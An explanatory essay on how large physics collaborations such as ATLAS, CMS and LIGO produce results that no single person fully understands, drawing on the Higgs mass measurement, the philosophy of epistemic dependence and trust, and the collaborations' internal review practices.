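# Distributed knowledge in big science: results that no single person fully understands

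## What it means that nobody grasps the whole result

Big science is research that needs very large teams and instruments, such as particle colliders and gravitational-wave detectors. Its results depend on distributed knowledge, meaning that thousands of specialists each contribute a part and none of them could carry out or check the whole. The measured mass of the Higgs boson is one such result. Physicists predicted this particle in the 1960s as part of an explanation of how elementary particles get their mass, and two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 2012. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) combines data from these experiments, ATLAS and CMS, and gives the mass as 125.09 ± 0.24 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass. This is about 133 times the mass of a proton.

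The joint ATLAS and CMS paper on the mass of the Higgs boson has 5,154 authors. Nine of its 33 pages describe the experiment and the data, and the rest list names, according to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015). That notice gives the uncertainty as ±0.25%, which is slightly too large. The measured mass is 125.09 ± 0.24 GeV, so the uncertainty is 0.19%, consistent with the "better than 0.2%" in ATLAS's official announcement, *LHC experiments join forces to zoom in on the Higgs boson* (2015).

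### The work beneath the number

A Higgs boson decays too quickly for anyone to observe it directly, so physicists work out its mass from what it decays into. The 2015 measurement used decays into two photons (particles of light) and decays into four leptons (here electrons or their heavier relatives, muons).

The work starts with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an underground ring 27 km long in which superconducting magnets at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero steer protons into collision. Detectors surround the collision points. In one of them, CMS, nearly 76,000 lead tungstate crystals measure the energy of photons and electrons. No computer could store every collision, so fast electronics and computers select which ones to keep, about one in 20,000 at ATLAS, according to *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN* (Hoecker, 2026), a talk by a physicist from the collaboration. Most of the events kept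 are still background. The two-photon sample of 2015 held several hundred Higgs decays per experiment, with a signal-to-background ratio of a few percent.

Calibration turns the light in a crystal into an energy, and a more recent CMS paper, *A measurement of the Higgs boson mass in the diphoton decay channel* (2026), shows how much work this takes. Radiation from the collisions slowly clouds the crystals, so a laser system tracks the loss of transparency. The damage is mainly at the front face of each crystal, and a photon starts its shower of particles about 7 mm deeper than an electron does, so a calibration made with electrons doesn't transfer exactly to photons. Physicists still calibrate mostly with electrons because they come in large numbers from decays of the Z boson, whose mass earlier experiments had measured very precisely. The CMS team worked in three stages. They matched electron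 energies in data and simulation, used further simulation to correct for the difference between electrons and photons, and then measured the remaining discrepancy using photons from a rarer Z decay. The correction factors from this last stage range from 0.990 to 1.000. If both photon energies are wrong by 1%, the mass is also wrong by 1%, or 1.25 GeV, which is about five times the whole uncertainty of the 2015 result.

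The measurement relies on simulation throughout. Correcting for crystal damage alone took three programs: one for particle showers, one for radiation damage and one that traces light through the crystal. Other programs simulate the collisions themselves. The measurement also depends on theory. Higgs decays into two photons interfere with ordinary production of photon pairs, which is expected to shift the peak in the data by a few hundredths of a GeV. The 2015 joint paper neglected this shift as too small to matter, but the 2026 CMS paper includes it among the uncertainties.

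The statistical fit comes last. In 2015 it had about 300 adjustable parameters besides the ones of interest. Roughly 100 of these described the background in the two-photon sample, and most of the others stood for possible errors in the experiments or the theory.

### ATLAS, CMS and LIGO

ATLAS, one of two general-purpose detectors at the LHC, is 44 m long and 25 m in diameter and weighs about 7,000 tonnes. The collaboration that built and runs it is also called ATLAS. *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (October 2025), a paper on the software that tracks who qualifies as an author, reports over 6,000 active members, more than 2,500 of them authors. In February 2026 Hoecker counted 2,900 scientific authors, along with 1,200 doctoral students in physics and 1,300 engineers and technicians, at 248 institutes in 41 countries.

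The other is CMS, the Compact Muon Solenoid, which has the same scientific goals as ATLAS but different technical solutions and a different magnet design, according to CERN's *CMS*. It is about half as long as ATLAS and twice as heavy. The CMS Collaboration has over 6,000 people from 286 institutes in more than 60 countries. It took data from 2009 to 2026 and is now building components for an upgraded LHC that is due to deliver far higher collision rates from 2030.

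LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory, uses lasers at two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, to pick up gravitational waves, which are tiny stretches of space caused by events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration dates from 1997 and also handles the science for a smaller detector in Germany, according to LIGO's *Our Collaborations*. It had more than 1,600 scientists in May 2026, according to LIGO's *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a release about the latest catalogue of detections. LIGO publishes its observations jointly with Virgo in Italy (about 1,000 members) and KAGRA in Japan (more than 400). Together they had confirmed 390 events since 2015.

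### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

The ± 0.24 GeV on the Higgs mass combines two kinds of possible error, statistical and systematic. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each recorded decay gives the mass with a random scatter of 2 GeV. The average of 100 decays then has a statistical uncertainty of 2/√100 = 0.2 GeV, which falls to 0.1 GeV with 400 decays. Now suppose the energy calibration could be off by 0.1%. That error would shift every reading in the same direction by about 0.125 GeV, and averaging a million readings would not reduce the shift. Possible errors from the instrument, calibration or model are called systematic uncertainty, and collecting more data does not by itself remove them.

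Physicists combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root, so the total uncertainty with 400 decays is √(0.1² + 0.125²) = 0.16 GeV. This total is one sigma, the unit for how far a measurement lies from what is expected. If a theory predicted a mass 0.48 GeV away from the measured one, the two would disagree by three sigma, less than the five at which particle physicists customarily claim a discovery.

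In the 2015 measurement of the Higgs boson's mass, the statistical uncertainty was 0.21 GeV and the systematic uncertainty 0.11 GeV, which combine to 0.24 GeV. In the two-photon decays alone, the ATLAS and CMS results differed by 1.3 ± 0.6 GeV, or 2.1 sigma using unrounded values. Chance would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in 28, so it is not very worrying. The 2012 ATLAS discovery had a significance of 5.9 sigma. Background alone would fluctuate that far with a probability of about one in 590 million, though this figure depends on the accuracy of the background model.

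The balance between the two kinds of uncertainty has since shifted. In the two-photon measurement that CMS published in 2026, the systematic part (0.12 GeV) is larger than the statistical part (0.10 GeV). CMS Collaboration's *How much does the Higgs boson weigh?* reports that the collaboration has since combined both kinds of decay and reached 125.065 GeV with an uncertainty of 0.088 GeV, the most precise value from any single experiment. Anyone who knows a little statistics can see why 400 decays give a more precise result than 100, but only people who know the crystals can judge whether 0.12 GeV is a fair allowance for everything that might be wrong with the photon energies. The more data there are, the more of the error bar depends on their judgment.

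### Four senses of grasping a result

The claim that nobody grasps such a result could mean that nobody can do every step, that nobody can check every step from the records, that nobody understands even in outline how the steps fit together, or that nobody knows who is responsible for each step. The first two readings are true, and the last two are mostly false.

No individual can do every step. Merz and Sorgner (2022), in *Organizational complexity in big science*, interviewed 30 ATLAS members, from doctoral students to a deputy spokesperson, and describe a large, scattered membership working on highly specialized tasks. People move between tasks over a career, but following even this one detector from plan to first data took sixteen years, from ATLAS's letter of intent in 1992 to the LHC's start in 2008.

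Members routinely check steps within their own specialty from the records, since reading a calibration is quicker than making one. Checking the whole result this way is harder, partly because there is so much data, with more than two exabytes (two billion gigabytes) from the LHC stored around the world. It also requires expertise in every specialty involved. Someone who wants to check that photon showers start 7 mm deeper than electron showers can easily find the number, but to judge it they need to know how showers develop in lead tungstate and how far to trust the program that simulates them. Even if a complete archive let someone check each step, no one person would have the expertise to check them all.

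A physicist who has spent some years on an LHC analysis can plausibly outline how accelerator, detector, selection, calibration, simulation, theory and fit lead to the mass, in much more depth than the account above. Many senior members can probably do this, but fewer of the people who design one electronic component can. Someone who knows the outline can notice that a step is missing or that a claimed precision is implausibly high, but can't tell from it that a correction factor of 0.995 should have been 0.992.

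Members know only indirectly who answers for each step. Nobody knows 6,000 colleagues, but a member with a question about the muon chambers can find out whom to ask. Hoecker describes an executive board of system and activity leaders, all elected or endorsed by a board of institute representatives. There is typically no formal line management, so answering for a part means being able to explain and defend it, and need not involve giving orders. Outsiders have a much harder time finding out who did what. The joint paper lists its 5,154 authors without saying what each of them did, under authorship rules that reward membership and service, so a reader cannot tell who calibrated the photons. This knowledge also fades over time. The ATLAS discovery paper is dedicated to colleagues who did not live to see the full significance of their work, and others now have to answer for what they built.

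### Part-by-part understanding

A well-run collaboration can therefore hope for part-by-part understanding, in which each part of a result has at least one person who understands it and answers for it, even if nobody understands the whole. This is weaker than individual understanding but still demanding. It fails if a part has no one left who understands it, or if the person who understands it answers to nobody.

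The connections between parts also have to count as parts. If the condition covers only crystals, magnets and software, and nobody is responsible for how they fit together, the result can be wrong even when every part is sound. When ATLAS and CMS combined their data, they had to agree on how to treat the strength of the Higgs signal in the two-photon decays. CMS had been using two scale factors and ATLAS one. ATLAS adopted the second factor, and its mass measurement from those decays moved by about 0.04 GeV. Neither team had made a mistake; the number moved because of a choice about how to combine the two analyses.

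In *Science beyond individual understanding*, written shortly after the LHC first started, the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen (2008) distinguished results that are too long to hold in one head from results that involve too many distinct deep ideas for one person to master. The human genome is an example of the first kind. Nobody has memorized it, but some people deeply understand all the techniques that produced it. LHC results are of the second kind, as is Nielsen's other example, the proof in pure mathematics of the classification of the finite simple groups. He was writing about the justification of a fact and not its meaning, since plenty of physicists know what a Higgs boson is.

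The Higgs mass measurement is hard to grasp both because it involves a lot of rote work and because it relies on difficult ideas. The last stage of the CMS photon calibration produced corrections in 20 separate bins, and anyone who has understood one bin has more or less understood them all. Other parts require understanding an idea, such as why crystal damage affects photons and electrons differently, or why 300 uncertain parameters can go into one fit without making the answer meaningless. The number of authors is therefore a poor guide to how far a result exceeds individual understanding, because a thousand people can share out rote work. What counts as routine also depends on the user. Most analysts can run the simulation of a particle shower without thinking about the ideas inside it, although the result still depends on those ideas being right.

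Nielsen contrasts this with the astronomer Edwin Hubble, who in the 1920s could master every idea behind the discovery that the universe is expanding. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Hubble took many of the galaxy velocities from another astronomer, Vesto Slipher, though he could have judged how Slipher got them. Nielsen doesn't say how many deep ideas are too many, and his claim about the LHC is an informed judgment, but the list of work behind one mass measurement makes the claim hard to dispute.

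Nielsen worried about reliability. Peer review and replication serve science less well when an experiment is expensive to repeat and nobody fully understands it. A collaboration might go wrong in the way a market can crash, because its participants are all mistaken in the same way. Understanding each part separately gives no protection against an error that all the specialists share, and little against an error in a part that only one person can judge. Everyone else then has to take that person's word, and the philosopher John Hardwig's argument about trust in science starts from this predicament.

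## Believing on another person's evidence

Philosophers use the term epistemic dependence for believing something on another person's evidence because one does not have that evidence or could not judge it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that such beliefs can be rational and that most of what scientists know depends on them.

Hardwig's argument concerns two people, A and B, and a claim p, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A has studied the question and has evidence for p, meaning anything that counts toward establishing that p is true. B has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, perhaps because B knows that A has spent years on the relevant research. According to Hardwig, B then has a good reason to believe p too, even if B could never do, assess or understand A's research.

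Hardwig thought this kind of reason was odd because it is not evidence for p. The case for p does not get stronger when B learns of A's work, because A's evidence already existed. If B cites A, who cites someone else, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence, or nothing supports p.

An obvious objection is that B does have evidence. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature even for someone who has no idea how thermometers work, and an expert's word seems to be evidence in the same way. Hardwig replied in a footnote that if another expert, C, has evidence against p, only A's evidence counts against C's, and B's good opinion of A adds nothing. He added that B could have good reason to trust A even when there is no evidence for p. Neither reply settles the matter, since people treat thermometer readings as evidence even though a broken thermometer can mislead them.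 Hardwig conceded that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and said that most of the argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's. This claim is much harder to deny, because if A's evidence turns out to be worthless, B's belief loses its support, however carefully B chose whom to believe.

Hardwig's main reason for calling B's belief rational is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more than one person could check, so if rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more. Someone who insisted on judging everything alone would end up with cruder beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. B can ask other experts about A, but B then has to rely on them too. B can also refuse to believe A if B suspects bias or dishonesty. Hardwig noticed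 that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to A's peers, who can test A's arguments directly. If the best experts disagree, B should suspend judgment where possible.

### Forty-seven charm events

Scientists are often in B's position within their own field. Hardwig's example is an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, which contain a heavy type of quark and decay in under a trillionth of a second. The team fired high-energy photons into a tank of liquid hydrogen, called a bubble chamber, and photographed the trails that charged particles left in it.

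William Bugg, a physicist on the team, gave Hardwig rough figures for the work. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 collecting data. For the analysis, the team split into five regional groups, which went through 2.5 million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 charm events. The West Coast group alone spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. The article has 99 authors and fills three and a half journal pages, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it.

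Hardwig described the article as a measurement of how long charmed particles live, but Abe, Bacon and colleagues (1983), in *Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV*, measured a cross-section, which expresses how readily 20 GeV photons produce charmed particles. They had published the lifetimes earlier and used them as an input. The error does not affect Hardwig's argument, which the cross-section also illustrates well.

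*Charm photoproduction cross section at 20 GeV* gives the total as 63 nanobarns, with an uncertainty of +33 and −28. To calculate it, the team had to know how many charm events they had missed. They scanned the film twice and estimated that they had found 95% of them. They also examined pictures taken without the automatic trigger and worked out that the trigger caught 92%. The result also depended on which charmed particles the photons had produced. The team mostly could not determine this from the pictures, so they calculated the cross-section under several assumptions. The extremes were 47.9 and 93.2 nanobarns, and the team assumed an equal mixture of the two cases. Detection efficiencies average in a mixture, and the cross-section varies inversely with efficiency, so the combined value is 2 ÷ (1/47.9 + 1/93.2), or about 63, rather than the ordinary average of about 71. The article does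 not include this explanation, and a coauthor who had spent two years on the cameras could easily have been unable to give it.

The same collaboration later improved its equipment, pooled the new events with the old ones and reported a similar figure of about 62 nanobarns (Abe, Armenteros and colleagues, *Lifetime cross sections and production mechanisms*). This agreement is reassuring, but both figures came from the same people and apparatus, so they could contain the same mistakes.

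All 99 authors were experimentalists. According to Bugg, none of them could have made the changes to theory that their result might require, while most theorists could not have run the experiment. Neither group could have designed and built the equipment.

### The chain from A to E

Hardwig reduced such cases to a chain of five people. The last column of the table shows, in simplified form, how the chain applies to the charm experiment.

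| Person | Knows directly | Takes from others | Charm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | – | The film scan caught 95% of charm events |
| B | n | – | How long charmed particles live |
| C | If m, then o | m, from A | How many events to expect per nanobarn |
| D | If n and o, then p | n, from B; o, from C | The cross-section is 63 nanobarns |
| E | – | p, from D | A theorist reads the result |

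Suppose this is the only way to find out p. D can see that p follows from n and o but doesn't have the evidence for either. E has only D's word for p. A and B have evidence, but not for p. Does anyone know p?

If D and E know p, then people can know things "vicariously," without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding. Hardwig suggested that if they don't, the community of all five knows p although no member does, which raises the separate question of whether groups can know anything. In a footnote he also allowed a third response, denying that results reached this way are knowledge, but he found it unattractive because it would disqualify much of modern science.

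The choice is partly about how to use the word "know," but the chain also matters in practice. If someone challenges the figure of 63 nanobarns, E can only refer them to D, and D can defend the calculation but not the film scan. So E needs some way to tell whether the people earlier in the chain are reliable.

### Character, institutions and track records

Hardwig took up that problem in a second article, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), which uses the charm experiment again. He answered by appealing to the speaker's character. As Rolin summarizes it in *Trust in Science* (2020), a person's word is a good basis for belief if that person is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig called this trust "blind" because the person trusting lacks the evidence.

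Many philosophers reply that trust can be based on evidence. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, list the indirect evidence that people usually have: several sources giving the same report, signs that an informant is sincere and competent, and an expert's record of successful predictions. Institutions can supply evidence too. If fraud ends careers, E can rely on D's self-interest without knowing anything about D's character.

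Hardwig had anticipated the point about institutions and answered that none are "people-proof." According to Rolin, the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold has since made the objection more specific. Self-interest keeps scientists honest only if others detect and punish misconduct, but peer reviewers do not audit every stage of the research, and universities and journals often cannot impose serious penalties. Heavier monitoring may backfire, because some scientists take it as a sign of disrespect and stop trying to deserve trust. Rolin concludes that evidence about character and evidence about institutions supplement each other, which seems right, since each covers cases that the other misses.

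Another limit of indirect evidence is that a source's track record shows how often the source is right, but can't distinguish its sound results from its unsound ones. Miller illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that observations of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's general theory of relativity. Some historians argue that Eddington discarded 18 photographic plates without a scientific reason, though others dispute this. Miller imagines one newspaper reader in a world where Eddington did that, and another in a world where the team did everything properly. Both read the same headline and have the same evidence about Eddington's credentials. Both believe the theory, which is true, but Miller holds that only the second reader knows it, because of a difference in Eddington's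 evidence rather than the readers'. The limit on track records remains even if one disputes that use of "know."

*Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) proposes that scientists could do without trust. On this account, trusting colleagues means assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, while relying on them means assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on the best hitters even though they miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions but will ask again at the next chance. Machery accepts that most scientists do trust their collaborators and argues only that they don't have to. But reliance by itself supports only the belief that a report might be true. That isn't enough to publish the mass of the Higgs boson to within 0.2%, so a team that replaced trust with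 reliance would have to do much more checking.

### Opaque and translucent dependence

How well a scientist can check a colleague's work depends on how much of it she understands. Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, calls a scientist's dependence opaque if she lacks the expertise to do her colleague's work or to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague, her dependence is translucent. She can judge the results at least partly, but she still has to assume that the colleague followed the procedure properly. Many real cases fall between the two. A physicist who calibrates photon energies at ATLAS could judge fairly well whether the CMS corrections are plausible, whereas a specialist in the final statistical fit might have to accept them.

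Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, applied the distinction to Herschel, a space telescope that observed cold and distant objects from 2009 to 2013. Staff at a control center in Darmstadt received the raw signals and processed them first, and colleagues at a science center in Madrid did a general clean-up of the data. Separate teams for the three instruments converted detector readings into physical units and corrected them for measurement flaws. Finally, the astronomers who used the data processed it to suit their own questions. An error at any stage could pass into all the later ones, and an astronomer looking at a finished image might be able to judge the last stage but not the detector electronics.

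Even scientists with the relevant expertise couldn't always assess the work they depended on. When the telescope was found to point slightly off target, the manufacturer of its star tracker refused to disclose the specifications, which were industrial property, so the scientists had to measure and improve the pointing themselves. Each research group also had exclusive use of its data for about ten to twenty months. Programmers could understand any single step of the processing software, but nobody could follow all of its steps in a full run.

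To deal with this, users repeatedly queried anything odd they found in a map, and developers revised the software and ran it again. One astrophysicist, Vera Könyves, knew enough about all the specialties to mediate between them. The revisions stopped after two to four years, depending on the data product, and Jebeile suggests that the group can then regard the processing as robust. This is a sensible working rule, but revisions could also stop because the remaining errors don't look odd to anyone.

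### How errors add up along a chain

Every link in Hardwig's chain is a case of knowing, and people can only know what is true, so p must be true if every link holds. Real readers have only good reasons to think that each contributor is right, and weaker reasons to think that all of them are.

Suppose a result depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reader could therefore be almost certain of each contributor's work and still conclude that the whole probably contains an error. More honest colleagues would not help much, because the 1% chance of error at each step could come entirely from honest mistakes.

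Now suppose that checks correct nine errors in ten. Each step then has a 0.1% chance of containing an uncorrected error, and the chance that every step is right rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Without checks, people would have to make only one error per thousand steps to reach 90%. In general, with n steps, an error rate e and a proportion c of errors corrected, the chance that every step is right is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

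These numbers are invented, and the model is crude. It assumes that any error ruins the result, though many are too small to matter. It leaves out the chance that a checker will change a correct step to a wrong one. It also assumes a single sequence of steps, while careful teams try to calculate the same number in more than one way. Abe and colleagues compared the sensitivity of their experiment with the number of ordinary interactions on the same film, and recalculated the cross-section by a method that needed fewer assumptions about how charmed particles form. A disagreement would have revealed a mistake without anyone rechecking each step.

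Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that everything is right is higher than 37%, reaching 99% in the extreme case where all 100 steps fail together or not at all. But shared errors do harm by weakening the checks. Suppose that half of all errors come from assumptions that the checkers share, and that they miss all of those and catch nine in ten of the rest. With independent steps, the chance that everything is right then falls from 90% to about 58%. Trust can make this worse. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that scientists find it easier to trust people with recognizable training and methods. Colleagues chosen on that basis are also more likely to overlook the same mistakes.

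## How a collaboration turns many contributions into one result

A collider result passes through about seven stages between the collision and the published number, and different people are responsible for most of them.

### From collision to number

A system called the trigger selects which events to keep. An event is one crossing of two bunches of protons and contains dozens of collisions. Junk and Lyons (2020) report in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that the trigger in ATLAS or CMS handles about a billion collisions per second and runs several algorithms in parallel to suit different analyses. Nobody can recover an event that the trigger rejects, so each analysis team has to estimate what fraction of the events it wanted are missing.

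Reconstruction programs then turn the electronic signals, which at ATLAS come from about 100 million channels, into particle tracks and energies. Specialist groups at ATLAS study how well reconstruction works for each type of object, such as electrons or jets (sprays of particles from a quark or gluon), and recommend how everyone else should use those objects. According to ATLAS's *Experimental HEP Analyses*, a set of training slides, analysts apply scale factors to adjust the simulation where it doesn't match the detector. As an invented example, if the software identifies 94% of electrons in real data but 96% in simulation, each simulated electron counts as 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98.

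ATLAS first simulates the collision and the jets that form from quarks and gluons, using many programs written by outsiders. Further programs simulate the detector's response, add other collisions from the same crossing and convert everything into electronic signals. The analysis team chooses and tests the settings for the process it is looking for, and a central group produces the full sample. Simulated events then go through reconstruction like real ones. The team uses them to predict the background and checks the prediction in parts of the data where it expects almost no signal.

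To turn a count of events into a physical quantity, the team also has to know how many events it missed. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, in *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation*, counted up to nine efficiencies for identifying a single particle in an earlier search at CERN. If each of the nine were 95%, the experiment would identify 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the particles. If each were off by 1% independently, the product would typically be off by about 3%, but if they were all off in the same direction, it would be off by about 9%. So a specialist group has to report an efficiency, its uncertainty and which other errors are correlated with it. Without knowing the correlations, the people who do the final fit could understate the error even if every figure they received was reasonable.

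The same problem comes up when physicists combine channels, such as the two-photon and four-lepton decays of the Higgs boson. Two channels that rely on the same calibration aren't independent checks of it.

| Stage | What the next people receive | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Recorded events and an estimate of the fraction missed | The estimate, since the missing events no longer exist |
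| Reconstruction | Tracks and energies | That the software linked the right signals |
| Calibration | Corrections, efficiencies and uncertainties | That these hold for the events in this analysis |
| Simulation | Artificial events to compare with real ones | The physics models and the description of the detector |
| Background estimate | Expected amount and shape of the background | That it behaves the same way where the signal is |
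| Statistical fit | A result with its uncertainties | That the list of possible errors is complete |
| Combination | One number for all channels | That the teams treated shared errors consistently |

ATLAS teams document all this in an internal note, down to file names and software versions. A colleague should be able to repeat the analysis from the note, and reviewers work mainly from it.

### Review inside CMS and ATLAS

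In the review process CMS described in 2011, physicists propose an analysis to the conveners, who coordinate the relevant working group. If the conveners agree, the analysis goes into a database where any member can see who is working on it and ask to join. When the conveners think the analysis is far enough along, they hold a pre-approval meeting. The authors have to make their material available to the whole collaboration at least a week before. One author presents the work at the meeting, and the discussion can get heated.

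A review committee, typically three people appointed by the physics coordinator and the head of the publications committee, then takes over from the working group. Once the authors have answered questions from the committee and the meeting, they announce an approval talk two weeks ahead and freeze the documentation so that everyone reads the same version. After the talk, the committee approves the analysis or asks for more work. The draft paper also goes to everyone who will sign it, either during the approval process or after it. The authors, the committee and others go through the whole text together before sending it to a journal.

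The main steps are still in use. *CMS中国组2024年研究进展* (Hu, 2024), a progress report from the Chinese groups in CMS, lists pre-approval and approval talks, and *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) refers to the Analysis Review Committee as a current role. The figures given here for the committee's size and the notice periods are from 2011.

*A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar process at ATLAS. An editorial board reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing in the proposed form. The draft goes to the whole collaboration twice, with a meeting after each round, and then to the chair of the publication committee. The spokesperson or a delegate signs it off. The spokesperson is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of ATLAS results.

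Everyone can read every paper, but few people read them all closely. According to Hu, CMS publishes about 100 papers a year, and the 52 authors in the Chinese groups make up about 2% of those who sign, which implies some 2,600 signatories. Someone who spent one working day on each paper would need nearly half the working year. With three reviewers per paper, there are about 300 committee places a year, enough for each signatory to serve once every eight or nine years. CMS acknowledged in 2011 that not everyone would look at all the documentation, but said that the scrutiny was enough to ensure that no journal would reject a CMS paper.

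Journals might accept the papers because they are sound or because outside referees can't see enough to find the mistakes, so acceptance isn't strong evidence that the internal review catches errors. ATLAS (2020), answering questions from a European working group on how collaborations recognize individuals, opposed making its internal analysis notes public. Internal reviewers can see far more, but three people are unlikely to have the expertise to redo every calibration. If a specialist group's recommendation is wrong, the error can enter every paper that uses it. But many teams use the same recommendation, so someone may notice that it gives strange results.

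Review can also discourage new methods. ATLAS admitted that approval can be "long and sometimes painful," that it can outlast a student's or postdoc's time in the collaboration, and that unusual techniques may take especially long to approve. Reviewers can check a familiar method more quickly, but if every team uses it, their results will all share its faults.

### Five months on one signal

LIGO gave its first detection far more attention than a routine paper gets. On September 14, 2015, a program that looks for short bursts of any shape flagged a signal within three minutes, according to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026). The physicists Gabriela González and David Reitze describe what happened next in the American Physical Society newsletter *Matters of Gravity* (2016). The official observing run had not yet started. LIGO sometimes added fake signals to its data to test its methods,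 so members first had to establish, through many emails and phone calls, that nobody had added this one. They then changed the instruments as little as possible, so that the data they used to measure the noise would come from detectors in the same condition as when the signal arrived.

To rule out a local disturbance, the team used sensors around each detector. They had exposed the detectors to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration and measured how strongly each affected the output, so they could estimate how large a false signal a given sensor reading might explain. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) reports that environmental fluctuations during the second that contained the signal could account for at most 6% of its amplitude.

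The two detectors could also have picked up unrelated noise at the same moment by chance. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites. If analysts shift one detector's data by several seconds, the two recordings of a real wave no longer line up, and any remaining coincidences are due to chance. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes about a million such shifts, by whole numbers of seconds, together amounting to thousands of years of artificial observation.

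Simplified arithmetic shows why González, Reitze and their colleagues needed at least 15 days of data to reach five sigma. An observing time T allows about T/s shifts in steps of length s. Each shift provides another period of length T, for a total of T²/s. If this combined time contains no coincidence as strong as the real event, the probability of getting one by chance in the original period is below roughly T ÷ (T²/s) = s/T. Fifteen days is 1,296,000 seconds, so one-second steps give a limit of about 8 in 10 million, or 4.8 sigma. Five sigma requires less than 2.87 in 10 million, so the analysts need more data or shorter steps. Steps of a tenth of a second, still ten times the travel time, would be short enough.

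By the end of October the team had enough data to look at the result. *GW150914* (2016), a paper on the searches for merging black holes, gives a significance above 5.1 sigma. A separately written search that estimated the background differently confirmed the detection. The detection also did not depend on which noisy data the team excluded. In *Effects of Data Quality Vetoes on a Search for Compact Binary Coalescences* (2017), the signal has a strength of 23.6 on the search's scale, while the strongest background event reaches 13.3 without the noisy data and 15.5 with them.

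Time shifts can't reveal a disturbance that affects both sites at once, because shifting the data separates the two recordings of it, just as it does for a real wave. The team therefore looked for common causes and found none strong enough to explain the signal. They spent more months reviewing the methods and the calibration, estimating the masses of the black holes, writing the papers and waiting for peer review before the announcement on February 11, 2016. LIGO and Virgo had approved their procedure for validating a first detection in early September 2015, days before the signal arrived, so nobody could have designed it to suit this event.

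A collaboration with hundreds of detections can't spend five months on each. In LIGO's second observing run, operators had one minute to check that the instruments were working normally and that nothing unusual, such as a thunderstorm or a passing truck, had happened nearby, according to *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019). Software now does some of the environmental checks, but people still assess what it flags. For example, *Automated Evaluation of Environmental Coupling for Advanced LIGO Gravitational Wave Detections* (2023) describes a vibration at 50.6 hertz during a signal in 2019. About a second and a half earlier, the same sensor had picked up stronger vibrations that left no trace in the gravitational-wave data, so the weaker one was unlikely to have caused the signal.

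### What observers found at CERN

Knorr Cetina studied CERN physicists in the era of UA1 and UA2, two collider experiments dismantled in 1991, and compared them with molecular biologists. She found that the physicists spent more time on designing, building and understanding their own equipment than on anything to do with data. Between 1987 and 1990 the experiments took data in only four periods of about four months. Understanding the detector meant knowing what signals it would produce when a given physical process happened inside. When she suggested simply measuring the mass of the W particle, a physicist replied indignantly that nobody can read a mass off a detector like the time off a watch. Her informants said that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves" without simulations and theory.

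Knorr Cetina calls the way such experiments are run "management by content". Decisions depend on the technical content of the work and emerge from the expert groups that handle it, with little reliance on a chain of command. Her comparison shows well what is peculiar to particle physics, which is all she claimed for it. It doesn't measure whether this way of working leads to fewer mistakes, and UA1 and UA2 were much smaller than ATLAS.

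In *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN*, management researchers Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy (2014) studied how the designers of the ATLAS detector could choose between untested technologies when nobody understood the whole detector. They used two decades of archives, including 128,015 emails and 2,419 technical notes, along with 108 interviews and 12 field visits, most of them a week long. They found that working groups could only make recommendations. Major decisions went to a board on which each institute had one vote, and the vote usually confirmed a consensus that members had already reached.

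Much of the arguing took place in review panels, especially in 1993 and 1994. Supporters of rival designs for the calorimeter, which measures particle energies, sent each other written "nasty questions," as one of them put it, and had to answer by the next meeting. The panel discovered that the rivals had based their simulations on different assumptions, so it waited for results from prototypes. Anyone in ATLAS could follow the exchanges and join in. To attack another group's design, people had to learn how it worked. Tuertscher and colleagues call the result interlaced knowledge, pockets of shared knowledge within and between the groups that built different parts.

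This knowledge proved useful later, when engineers planned to cool the innermost part of the detector with binary ice because it removes heat so well. People working on other parts knew enough about the plan to point out what a water leak could do to their own equipment. In the previous section's terms, their dependence on the cooling engineers had become more translucent. A task force proposed evaporative cooling instead of binary ice.

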